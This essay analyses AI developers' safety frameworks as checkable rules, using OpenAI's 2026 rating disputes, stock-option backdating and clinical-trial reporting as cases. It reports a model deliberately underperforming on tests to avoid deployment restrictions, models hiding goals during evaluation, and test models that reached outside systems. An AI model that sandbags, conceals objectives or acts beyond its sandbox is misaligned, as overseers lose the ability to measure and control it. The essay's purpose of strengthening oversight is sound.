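Many rules in safety frameworks have the form "if a model reaches level X, do Y first", and the developer decides whether the model has reached level X. The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards left a gap in its reports, but a missing or low rating can have a larger effect, because the duties that depend on the rating then don't apply. OpenAI and its critics argued about such duties twice in 2026, in February over what a rating required and in July over whether a model should have had one.

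### How OpenAI rates a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each of its three risk categories. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model at either level, and also while it develops a Critical model.

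A rating starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has reached the level or ask for more research. The scores do not bind the group, because its finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group, although OpenAI's board of directors can reverse it. A log would record the scores as measurements and the rating as a judgment.

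### The disputed clause

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was at that level, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In one, a set of simulated attacks on emulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor completed eight. OpenAI therefore could not rule out the High level and applied it as a precaution.

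For a model at this level, the framework's requirements include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". An appendix describes these safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from, for example, sabotaging research or evading oversight while employees are using it.

The Midas Project read the clause literally, as requiring these safeguards before large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the clause was ambiguous. It had written in the system card that the safeguards are required only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions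 without human direction.

The framework does contain the phrase "in conjunction with", but in the neighbouring column, which describes risks. OpenAI explains there that a model able to bypass its technical safeguards could undermine the company's control over every other risk if the model also had long-range autonomy. One can reasonably argue that a safeguard is needed only where the risk exists.

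Even so, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The requirements column contains no such condition. In the appendix that the clause cites, "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the claims OpenAI can establish to show that its safeguards are good enough. Showing that a model lacks autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement rather than an exemption from it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also found the text unambiguous, as did two commentators whom Gallagher cites.

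There was some doubt about whether a High cyber rating requires misalignment safeguards before anyone had a stake in the answer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, listed these safeguards among the consequences of the rating but added the word "probably". Another passage in the framework adds to the doubt. In a table of less developed risk areas, the entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High "in any of the Tracked Categories". Read literally, this would cover a model that is High only in biology, whether or not it is autonomous. But the column's heading is "Potential response", so the passage may describe a plan rather than a duty.

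### Two formulas and one set of entries

Let High(m, t) mean that model m has a High cyber rating at time t, Internal(m, t) that the developer is using it internally on a large scale, and Guard(m, s) that the required misalignment safeguards were in place at time s. The Midas Project's rule is:

`∀m ∀t: High(m, t) ∧ Internal(m, t) → ∃s (s ≤ t ∧ Guard(m, s))`

OpenAI's rule adds the condition Auto(m, t), meaning that the model has long-range autonomy:

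`∀m ∀t: High(m, t) ∧ Auto(m, t) ∧ Internal(m, t) → ∃s (s ≤ t ∧ Guard(m, s))`

OpenAI kept no public log, but its system card and its statement to Fortune supply most of the entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Cyber rating | High, as a precaution |
| Autonomy finding | Not demonstrated, based on substitute tests and expert judgment |
| Internal use | Employees use the model for coding |
| Misalignment safeguards | None that OpenAI considered adequate for a formal report |

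The last entry concerns OpenAI's monitoring of how its employees used coding models. The monitoring had been running for five months but didn't block actions as they happened. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that such monitoring would be inadequate for a report on the risks of internal deployment.

If the internal use was large-scale, the Midas Project's formula gives "violated", because the model was High and the safeguards were missing. OpenAI's formula gives "satisfied", because Auto is false, which makes the left side of the arrow false, so the rule requires nothing.

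This result depends on how the log records doubt. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because the model had not demonstrated any. The company also admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks in a computer's command line. Suppose the rule applied the same caution to both abilities:

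`∀m ∀t: High(m, t) ∧ ¬RuledOut(Auto, m, t) ∧ Internal(m, t) → ∃s (s ≤ t ∧ Guard(m, s))`

The verdict would then be "violated" unless somebody at OpenAI had signed an entry stating that the substitute tests ruled autonomy out.

It is hard to tell whether such an entry would have been justified. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. But when the security company Irregular tested whether the model could plan and carry out attacks in several stages, it solved none of the challenges. The framework defines long-range autonomy as enough autonomy to carry out something like a severe cyberattack without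 human direction, a much higher bar than many hours of useful work.

### What a published formula would have settled

If OpenAI had published either formula in April 2025, nobody could have disputed in February whether autonomy was a condition. A formula must either include Auto as a condition or omit it, whereas a table can list a risk in one column and a requirement in the next without stating how they are connected. If OpenAI had added Auto later, the change would have had a date and a version number. Instead, OpenAI published its clarification in the document that accompanied the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

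The two sides would still have argued about the model itself. Under OpenAI's formula, they would have disagreed about the autonomy finding, for which there was no agreed test. Under the Midas Project's formula, OpenAI could have filed a safeguards report arguing that the model lacked autonomy, and the dispute would have been over whether the report was convincing.

The Midas Project's formula would have required OpenAI to produce a report before large-scale internal use, and a monitor could have checked that the report existed. Under OpenAI's formula, a developer that makes no finding on autonomy doesn't have to do anything. A further presence rule could close this gap by requiring an autonomy entry for every model rated High, with one of the values "shown", "ruled out" or "not ruled out" and a list of the tests used.

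Someone would still have to decide whether the finding was right, and Gallagher notes that no independent body settles such disputes before a model is released. The California attorney general's office told Fortune it could not comment on potential or ongoing investigations.

### A rule that never applied

In July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had not released.

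The framework gives two definitions of Critical in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*, reports that several critics thought the prototype met the definition. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that a plain reading supported that view, but that the words "of all severity levels" left room for dispute because the incident may not have involved the most severe kinds of flaw. That doubt affects only the first definition. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical.

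A Critical rating would have had serious consequences. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. If Standard(u) means that OpenAI specified them at time u, the rule is:

`∀m ∀s ∀t: Critical(m, s) ∧ s ≤ t ∧ Develop(m, t) → ∃u (u ≤ t ∧ Standard(u))`

OpenAI never rated the prototype Critical. In September it gave that rating to a later model, Astra, and called it the first at that level. A log for the prototype would therefore contain no entry of type Critical, so the left side of the formula would be false at every moment. The verdict would be "satisfied" no matter how dangerous the model was or how long OpenAI kept developing it.

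Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A harmless model that could never reach the Critical level also satisfies the rule this way, so the log shows no violation in either case. The monitor could at least report "never triggered" separately from "triggered and followed". Readers would then know that the log contains no evidence that the developer followed the rule, but not whether the rule should have applied.

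The missing rating may not have been a breach either. The framework requires tests before deployment, and it covers agents used only inside the company if they are significant and represent a substantial advance. OpenAI described the prototype as an internal research model that it had never intended to release. The Safety Advisory Group decides when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it would take the matter to the group after it finished reviewing the incident. By then it had deactivated the prototype, so an order to halt its development would have had little effect, though an earlier rating might have had more.

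The incident also weakened OpenAI's defence from February. Johnston argued that a model that had reportedly operated independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and he asked where the safeguards were. If he was right about GPT-5.6 Sol, it met both of OpenAI's own conditions. The verdict would then depend on whether OpenAI's internal monitoring met the required standard, which outsiders cannot determine.

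### Astra from August to September

OpenAI described its handling of Astra in four announcements: OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
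| 6 or 7 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out the Critical level for Astra |
| 7 August | It announces a pause in Astra work that does not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Some Astra training meets the requirements, but many other tasks and the largest planned training run are on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | It announces that Astra is Critical and that the safeguards are sufficient for release |
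| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The date of the August conclusion is uncertain. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had reached the conclusion "last night", but its later announcement gives the date as 7 August. These could both be true if OpenAI decided after midnight, but a log entry would have settled the date.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow down Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The framework's word is "halt", and OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. Whether this broke the rule depends on two dates:

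| Astra counts as Critical from | OpenAI's standard counts as specified from | Verdict on Astra training in mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, when OpenAI announced the rating | Any date | Satisfied |
| 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule it out | 7 August, with the new security requirements | Satisfied |
| 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule it out | 1 September, when OpenAI called the safeguards sufficient | Violated |

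If Astra became Critical only on 1 September, the rule was met throughout August only because it didn't yet apply. A developer could then keep training a model for weeks while gathering evidence for a rating it already expected. Counting Astra as Critical from 7 August is more consistent with OpenAI's approach in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out.

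It is less clear when OpenAI specified a Critical standard. On 7 August the company referred to "strengthened security control requirements" and paused the work that fell short of them. The halting rule requires only that OpenAI specify a standard, so these requirements may be enough, in which case the verdict would be "satisfied". But OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the standard had to appear in the framework, the August training broke the rule.

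A separate clause requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while a Critical model is still in development. OpenAI's finding of 1 September concerned release, so a monitor checking the August training against this clause would need an earlier signed finding.

The word "development" causes another problem. OpenAI said the larger training runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. If it restarted one on 28 August, a rule that identified models by their hashes would not count the run as developing Astra, although the resulting model might be more dangerous. A halting rule therefore has to cover successors as well as the rated model.

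Despite these doubts, the August rule was far more useful than the July one. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within about a day, so outsiders had a starting date, which they had lacked for the prototype. They could then compare each later announcement with the promise to halt.

### Making sure that a rating exists

The simplest repair is to require a rating for every model before anyone uses it:

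`∀m ∀t: Use(m, t) → ∃s ∃k (s ≤ t ∧ Rating(m, s, k))`

Here k is the level, and one of its permitted values should be "Critical not ruled out". The prototype would have broken this rule on its first day of use if nobody had rated it. But a developer has to run a model to rate it, and the July incident happened during such a test. The rule would therefore have to allow a provisional rating based on forecasts, with strict controls until the tests are complete. Strict controls can take substantial computation. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used by the activity it monitors.

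A required rating can also be too low. A developer gains more by avoiding a rating when that rating carries stronger duties. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying the policy created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

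An outside rater would have less to gain. The rule could require an independent organisation's signature, which a monitor could check against a list of approved keys. However, outsiders usually see only what the developer shows them. After the July incident, OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. Their 91-page report could not establish what the models had been capable of a month earlier. The framework also treats outside opinions as optional evidence, which OpenAI's leadership may overrule.

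Outside raters can disagree too. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all of OpenAI's cyber thresholds and succeeded in 86% of attempts at Irregular's simulated network attacks, but it solved nothing in Irregular's test of multi-stage operations. A rater who relied on that last test might have put the model below High, the rating OpenAI chose out of caution.

A trigger based on a raw score would leave less room for such choices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. For OpenAI's simulated attacks, with x as the share of scenarios completed, the rule might be:

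`∀m ∀t ∀x: Range(m, t, x) ∧ x ≥ 0.75 → ∃s (t ≤ s ≤ t + 7 days ∧ Guard(m, s))`

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.80 and would have triggered the rule, while its predecessor, which scored 0.53, would not have. Nobody would have needed to decide whether to rate either model High. But the score depends on the test settings. OpenAI counted a scenario as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and a stricter standard could have put the same model below 0.75. The rule would therefore have to specify the number of attempts and the version of the test.

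Tests can also become less reliable over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training. It built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. A rule tied to ExploitBench would have been triggered, but perhaps for the wrong reason. A rule that let OpenAI choose the replacement test would have given it control over the trigger again.

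A model may also score below its real ability. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A low score would then keep the rule from applying to the kind of model that misalignment safeguards are meant to contain. OpenAI's framework calls for testing methods that overcome this behaviour, or for a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability, but choosing that estimate again requires judgment.

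For these reasons, a score is better suited to triggering a review than to replacing the rating. If a score above 0.75 required the developer to sign a rating within seven days, the committee could still decide that the test was misleading, but it would have to do so on a known date, with the score already in the log. The score would also need a presence rule. Without one, a developer could again satisfy the rule by never running the test.

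### Whether SB 53 required a report in July

SB 53's duty to report incidents also depends on a classification. The 15-day deadline starts only when a developer discovers a "critical safety incident", a legal term unrelated to OpenAI's Critical level. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

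On that view, the incident rule was vacuously satisfied because OpenAI had no deadline to meet. The state's position supports this verdict as well as the developer's, whereas only the developer's did for the unrated prototype. Requiring a rating entry would not have changed the verdict, because the law's definition of an incident limited the rule. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

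## Dates supplied by the party being checked: stock options and clinical trials

A developer that rates its own models usually also supplies the dates of its own tests and approvals. A log proves when it accepted an entry. If an entry accepted on Thursday states that a committee met on Monday, the only evidence for the Monday date is the signer's word. Companies have had similar freedom over the dates of stock option grants and clinical trials. A company gained from dating an option grant too early, while a later trial date postpones a deadline. Researchers have measured how these dates and deadlines worked in practice.

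### Why companies backdated stock options

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Companies usually set this price equal to the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a company grants its chief executive 100,000 options on 28 March, when a share costs $30. If the paperwork gives the date as 3 March, when a share cost $20, the executive can buy each share for $10 less, or $1 million less in total.

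The company could openly have set the price at $20 on 28 March, but this would have been expensive. According to the finance professors Randall Heron (whose name the invented AI model shares by coincidence) and Erik Lie, in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (2006), the accounting rules of the time let companies record no expense for options granted at the market price, but a discount counted as an expense. A discount could also cost the company a tax deduction for executive pay above $1 million a year. By backdating the grant, the company could give the discount and avoid both costs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, alleged that the software company Peregrine Systems looked back between quarterly board meetings for the day with the lowest price and declared it the grant date. The SEC put the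 unrecorded expense at about $90 million.

Slow reporting made it easy to backdate stock options. Until August 2002, many executives did not have to report a grant until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year, so a grant from January could stay unreported until the following February. Since 29 August 2002, they have had to report grants within two business days.

### The price pattern before and after the two-day rule

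If companies pick grant dates by looking back for a low, share prices should fall before the recorded dates and rise after them. Heron and Lie looked for this pattern in abnormal returns, which are changes in a share's price beyond what general market factors predict. They left out grants that companies appeared to have scheduled in advance.

| Grants to chief executives | 30 trading days up to the grant | 30 trading days after it |
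|---|---|---|
| January 2000 to August 2002, larger companies | −5.61% | +3.67% |
| After the rule, larger companies | −1.03% | +0.99% |
| After the rule, filed within one trading day | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| After the rule, filed after two days | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| After the rule, filed after three days | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| After the rule, filed later still | −3.14% | +7.31% |

The last four rows cover companies of all sizes, so they can't be compared directly with the first row. For grants filed within a day, neither figure differs significantly from zero.

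Heron and Lie found no significant price rise after grants that executives reported at once. If executives had been timing real grants to come just before good news, rather than backdating them, prices should have risen after these grants too. Heron and Lie accept that closer scrutiny after the collapse of Enron may have discouraged backdating, but this would not explain why the pattern depended on the filing delay. The comparison is imperfect because executives chose how quickly to file, and those with nothing to hide may have filed sooner.

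### How many grants had false dates

Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated the number of manipulated grants from 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005. For each grant, they took the share's return in the 20 trading days after the recorded date and subtracted its return in the 20 days before. With honest dates, about half of these differences should be negative. If a share p of the grants is manipulated and all of these have positive differences, the share q of negative differences is:

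`q = 0.5 × (1 − p), and therefore p = 1 − 2q`

Just over 43% of the differences were negative, which gives an estimate that 13.6% of grants were manipulated. By a similar calculation, 29.2% of the companies had manipulated a grant at some point. The estimates include some practices other than backdating, but these seem to have been rare. Among grants that executives reported within one day, an estimated 0.3% were manipulated.

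The two-day rule mattered most for unscheduled grants at the market price, where a company has both a reason and an opportunity to choose a false date:

| Unscheduled grants at the market price | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 23.0% |
| After the rule, all | 10.0% |
| After the rule, filed on time | 7.0% |
| After the rule, filed late | 19.9% |

A short deadline for recording an event therefore leaves less room for a false date, if people meet it. Executives filed 34% of grants late in the last four months of 2002, and still filed 13% late in 2005. Even a two-day deadline left some room, because share prices can move a lot in that time. In their earlier study, Heron and Lie recommended requiring reports on the day of the grant or the next day.

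This method depended on thousands of option grants and on share prices, which outsiders record. It could estimate how many grant dates were false but couldn't prove that any particular date was. A developer runs too few evaluations for such statistics, and they have no comparable outside record.

### How the TrialsTracker finds overdue trials

In the United States, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires sponsors of certain clinical trials to submit their results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Sponsors have one year from the primary completion date, which is when researchers last measure a trial's main outcomes. If sponsors leave out disappointing results, doctors may think a treatment works better than it does.

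The FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website from the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, checks this deadline automatically. As the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains, the registry doesn't publish which trials the law covers, so the program works this out from other public fields. It then reads the completion date and looks for results. For a trial c on day t, with D(c) as the completion date, the test is roughly:

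`Overdue(c, t) = Covered(c) ∧ t > D(c) + 1 year + 30 days ∧ ¬∃u (u ≤ t ∧ Results(c, u))`

The extra 30 days allow for delays in posting. If a trial's completion date is 15 May 2025, the results are due by 15 May 2026, and the tracker lists the trial as overdue from 15 June. If the sponsor has a certificate allowing a delay, the tracker adds two years, the maximum allowed. If the registry contains only an anticipated completion date, the tracker uses that date, as the law provides.

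DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, applied a similar test to the whole registry as it stood on 16 September 2019. Of 316,342 trials, 4,209 were due to report under the law:

| Status of the 4,209 trials | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Results submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
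| No results submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

In total, 63.8% had submitted results at some point. The US government was one of the worst sponsors, submitting results on time for 31.4% of its trials. Sponsors with many registered trials did much better than those with few, so inexperience may explain some of the failures.

DeVito and colleagues could rely on the dates sponsors had entered with some confidence, because the law holds sponsors to their own registry data. A sponsor that reports on time but has entered too early a completion date still appears late and counts as having broken the law. The researchers excluded trials when missing or confidential data made it unclear whether a trial's results were due.

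### What happened to the overdue trials

The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. At the tracker's rate of $11,569 a day, a sponsor whose results were a year overdue could owe $4.2 million. But as of July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list contained only eight notices of noncompliance since April 2021 and no penalty for any of them. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent two more letters in October.

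On 30 March 2026, the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results. The FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers had no results in the registry. This is lower than the 36.2% from 2019, but the two analyses may not have counted the same kinds of trial.

DeVito and colleagues attribute the poor compliance to a lack of enforcement. Anyone could look up an overdue trial on the tracker, but the trial's sponsor had little reason to fear a fine. The tracker itself went without updates from February 2024 to March 2025, according to the Bennett Institute's *The FDAAA TrialsTracker is Back Online!* (2025), because its software had aged, the registry had changed its website and the project had no funding for maintenance. It was running again in November 2026.

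### Amended dates and switched outcomes

Sponsors can amend a trial's completion date. If the sponsor in the earlier example changed 15 May 2025 to 30 September 2025, the results would be due four and a half months later. The change may be honest, since trials often recruit patients more slowly than planned, but a program that reads only the current record would not detect it. DeVito and colleagues downloaded the registry at least 15 times a month, and comparing such copies would show when a date had changed.

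An append-only log keeps every version, so a rule could treat changes to a forecast differently from changes to a date that has already passed. For example, a sponsor that announces in March that a trial will end in September instead of May is revising a plan. If it announces the change the following April, a month before the results are due, it should have to give a reason, and the original deadline should apply until someone accepts the reason.

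Switched outcomes are harder to detect, and the tracker checks only that results have arrived. A sponsor may register one main outcome, such as survival after a year, and then emphasise another in the published paper because the drug did better on it. The Bennett Institute notes that journals often allow this misreporting. To find it, people have had to read the registered plan alongside the paper, because the two may describe the same outcome in different words or different outcomes in similar words.

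### Limiting false dates in an AI log

An entry in an AI log can have two times. The entry time is when the log accepted it, and the event time is when, according to the signer, the event happened. With a(e) for the entry time, c(e) for the claimed event time and w for the longest permitted delay, the equivalent of the two-day rule is:

`∀e: c(e) ≤ a(e) ≤ c(e) + w`

Suppose the event really happened at time τ and the developer recorded it afterwards, so that τ ≤ a(e). The claimed time can then be too early by at most w:

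`τ − c(e) ≤ a(e) − c(e) ≤ w`

If the log accepts an approval only within one hour of its stated signing time (w = 1 hour), nobody can backdate an approval from Thursday to Monday. The limit can be this short because software can submit an approval as soon as somebody signs it, but the log needs a procedure for outages.

The rule does not stop a developer from giving a date that is too late. If a developer logs the start of internal use weeks late and says it has just happened, the stated time matches the time of the entry, and the entry passes. This postpones whatever is due, as a later completion date does for a trial. Automatic entries from the computing cluster would make this kind of misdating harder.

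The log should accept late entries even if the rule forbids them, because a late report of an incident is better than none and a rejected entry leaves no trace. The rule can still exclude a late entry as proof of the earlier date. A developer that approved a release on time but forgot to record it would then fail the test, much as a sponsor with a wrong completion date can under the FDAAA.

### Committing to a plan before the test

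A developer can also use the log to commit to an evaluation plan before running the test. The plan might specify the model's hash, 200 biology questions, ten attempts at each and a limit of 40 points. The developer enters a hash of the plan in the log, which doesn't reveal the plan itself. After the test, the developer publishes the plan or shows it to an auditor, who can recompute the hash. If the model scored 47 and someone then raised the limit to 50, the changed plan's hash would not match the one in the log.

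For a result on model m under the plan with hash p, the rule is:

`∀m ∀p ∀s: Result(m, p, s) → ∃r (r < s ∧ Plan(m, p, r))`

This is much like registering a trial's main outcome in advance. An AI log could make switched outcomes easier to find if the plan and the result used the same labelled fields. A program could then compare the planned limit, number of attempts and set of questions with the reported ones, and a person would need to read only the free text.

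Outsiders could guess a short, predictable plan from its hash by hashing likely versions, so the developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. A developer could also enter five plans and later reveal only the most flattering one, unless a pairing rule required a result or an explanation for each.

A more serious gap is that the developer could run the test first, write a plan to suit the score, enter the plan's hash and wait a few days before entering the result. A plan that left the choice of questions to chance could prevent this. For example, the developer could commit to a bank of 5,000 questions, and a public random number issued the next day would select 200 of them. The developer could not have known the selection earlier, so a result on those questions must come from after the commitment, although the developer could still have practised on the whole bank.

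### An approval written after the release

The developer of the invented model Heron 4 makes it public at 10:00 on 13 October 2026, and nobody has approved the release. Two days later a journalist asks who did. The chief safety officer writes an approval that afternoon and dates it to the day before the release:

| Entry | Claimed event time | Entry time |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation result | 9 October, 16:30 | 9 October, 17:00 |
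| Release | 13 October, 10:00 | 13 October, 10:05 |
| Approval | 12 October, 16:00 | 15 October, 15:00 |

A monitor that used the claimed times would place the approval 18 hours before the release and return the verdict "satisfied". By entry time, the approval came more than two days after the release, so the verdict is "violated". The approval was entered 71 hours after its claimed time, which would also break a one-hour limit on late entries.

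A more careful developer could delay the release entry too. Suppose the officer signs the approval at 15:00 on 15 October with its true date, and the deployment team logs the release at 16:00 as having just happened. The entries are now in the right order and neither looks late. Customers had in fact been using Heron 4 since 13 October, but only a check against evidence outside the log would expose the deception.

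Four kinds of misconduct show what each measure can catch:

| What the developer does | Order of entry times | One-hour limit | Plan hash | Public release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the approval two days late and backdates it | Exposes it | Exposes it | No help | Exposes it |
| Writes it 40 minutes after release and backdates it by an hour | Exposes it | No help | No help | Exposes it if outsiders know the time of release |
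| Writes it two days late and logs the release after it | No help | No help | No help | Exposes it |
| Raises the pass mark after seeing the score | No help | No help | Exposes it | No help |

In the second row, the limit doesn't help if the developer backdates the approval by an hour or less. The public release date works in the first three rows because it is compared with the approval's entry time, which the developer can't change. If Heron 4 had been for internal use only, it would have had no public release date, and the third deception could have succeeded.

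### True dates on a sham evaluation

None of these measures detects a worthless evaluation that the developer logs on time. For example, a developer commits on 1 October to a plan with 200 easy questions and one attempt at each. The evaluators run the test on 5 October and log the score within minutes. The safety officer approves the release on 9 October, and the model becomes public on 13 October. Every date is accurate, the plan matches its hash and the log satisfies every rule, but a harder test might have shown that the model could help someone make a weapon.

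The commitment ensures that the published plan is the one the developer entered, so critics have something definite to examine. A biologist reading it could object that the questions are too easy or that one attempt is too few. But a developer may have good reason to keep questions about weapons secret, and then only an auditor with access could make those objections.

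## Rewriting judgment rules so that a log can test them

The central rule of most frameworks is that the developer releases a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice has the same rule. According to a Future of Life Institute comparison of the Code with the frameworks of 2025, signatories must decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether they deem its systemic risks acceptable. As a formula:

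`∀m ∀t: Release(m, t) → Acceptable(m, t)`

A program can look up Release in the log, but it can only return Acceptable as an open question. However, the developer can log facts about how it decided whether Acceptable was true, and a program can test those facts.

### Why no predicate captures "acceptable"

Suppose two models have identical logs, but one is harmless and the other has a dangerous goal that it hides during tests. A predicate reads only the log entries, so it gives both models the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make the same point about testing in general. They accept that tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a certain ability, but argue that tests can't establish that it has no hidden objectives.

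Acceptability can also depend on other companies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists six developers whose frameworks indicate that they consider how much risk a model adds to the risk from competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A release that was unacceptable on Monday might be acceptable on Wednesday if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model on Tuesday, even though nothing in the developer's own log has changed.

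A developer could try to replace the word with a number. Let p be the yearly probability of each kind of disaster and d the number of deaths it would cause. The rule might then limit the expected deaths to fewer than one a year:

`p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ < 1`

A program can check this sum, but someone has to estimate the probabilities. For a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, a probability of 1 in 20,000 gives 0.5 expected deaths and passes, while 1 in 5,000 gives 2 and fails. With current evidence, we could hardly tell which of those two probabilities is closer to the truth. Setting the limit at one death is also a decision about how much risk a company may impose on other people, which no test can settle.

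### Five conditions that a program can check

Heron's approval was a recorded judgment, an entry that shows what a named person concluded but not whether they were right. A testable release rule can start from such an entry and add conditions to it. The example is Heron 5, another invented model:

| Date (2026) | Entry | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Lists of the product team and of the review panel (Ito, Lindqvist, Okafor) | Board of directors |
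| 9 November | Biology test: 38 out of 100 | Evaluation team |
| 11 November | Misuse filter stops 96% of attacks | Evaluation team |
| 12 November | Misuse filter stops 81% of a newer set of attacks | Evaluation team |
| 16 November | Remaining risk is acceptable; cites the results of 9 and 11 November | Chief safety officer |
| 17 November | Ito and Okafor agree, Lindqvist disagrees | Each panel member |
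| 18 November | Public release | Deployment team |

The weakest version of the rule requires only that a signed risk determination exists. This is a document d in which a named person states that the remaining risk of model m is acceptable, and s is the time at which the log accepted it:

`∀m ∀t: Release(m, t) → ∃d ∃s Determination(d, m, s)`

A named person then has to answer for the decision. But no log can show that this rule was broken, just as none can show that a promise to report "eventually" was broken.

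Adding `s < t` removes this fault by turning the condition into an order rule. Heron 5 passes because the determination came two days before the release.

The determination should also name its evidence. A rule that lets the signer choose the evidence would allow them to leave out bad results, so it is better to require every result e that the log accepted before the determination:

`∀e ∀r: Result(e, m, r) ∧ r < s → Cites(d, e)`

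Heron 5 fails this rule because the chief safety officer did not cite the result of 12 November. The officer may have thought the newer attacks were unrealistic, but the rule would have required citing the result and giving that reason. A model with no test results would pass automatically, so the rule also needs a list of required tests.

The fourth condition is a signature on the determination from a reviewer q outside the product team:

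`∃q ∃u (s < u ∧ u < t ∧ Signs(q, d, u) ∧ Panel(q, m) ∧ ¬Team(q, m))`

This means someone not responsible for launching the product has looked at the decision, or at least claims to have. The board named the panel before the tests began, so it couldn't choose reviewers based on their views of the results. But all three reviewers may own shares in the company and report to the same chief executive.

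The last condition concerns dissent. If the rule said only that the developer must record any dissent, an empty record could mean that nobody disagreed or that nobody wrote it down. Each panel member should therefore have to file exactly one view v, which can be "agree", "disagree" or "abstain", with reasons:

`∀q: Panel(q, m) → ∃!v ∃u (s < u ∧ u < t ∧ View(q, d, v, u))`

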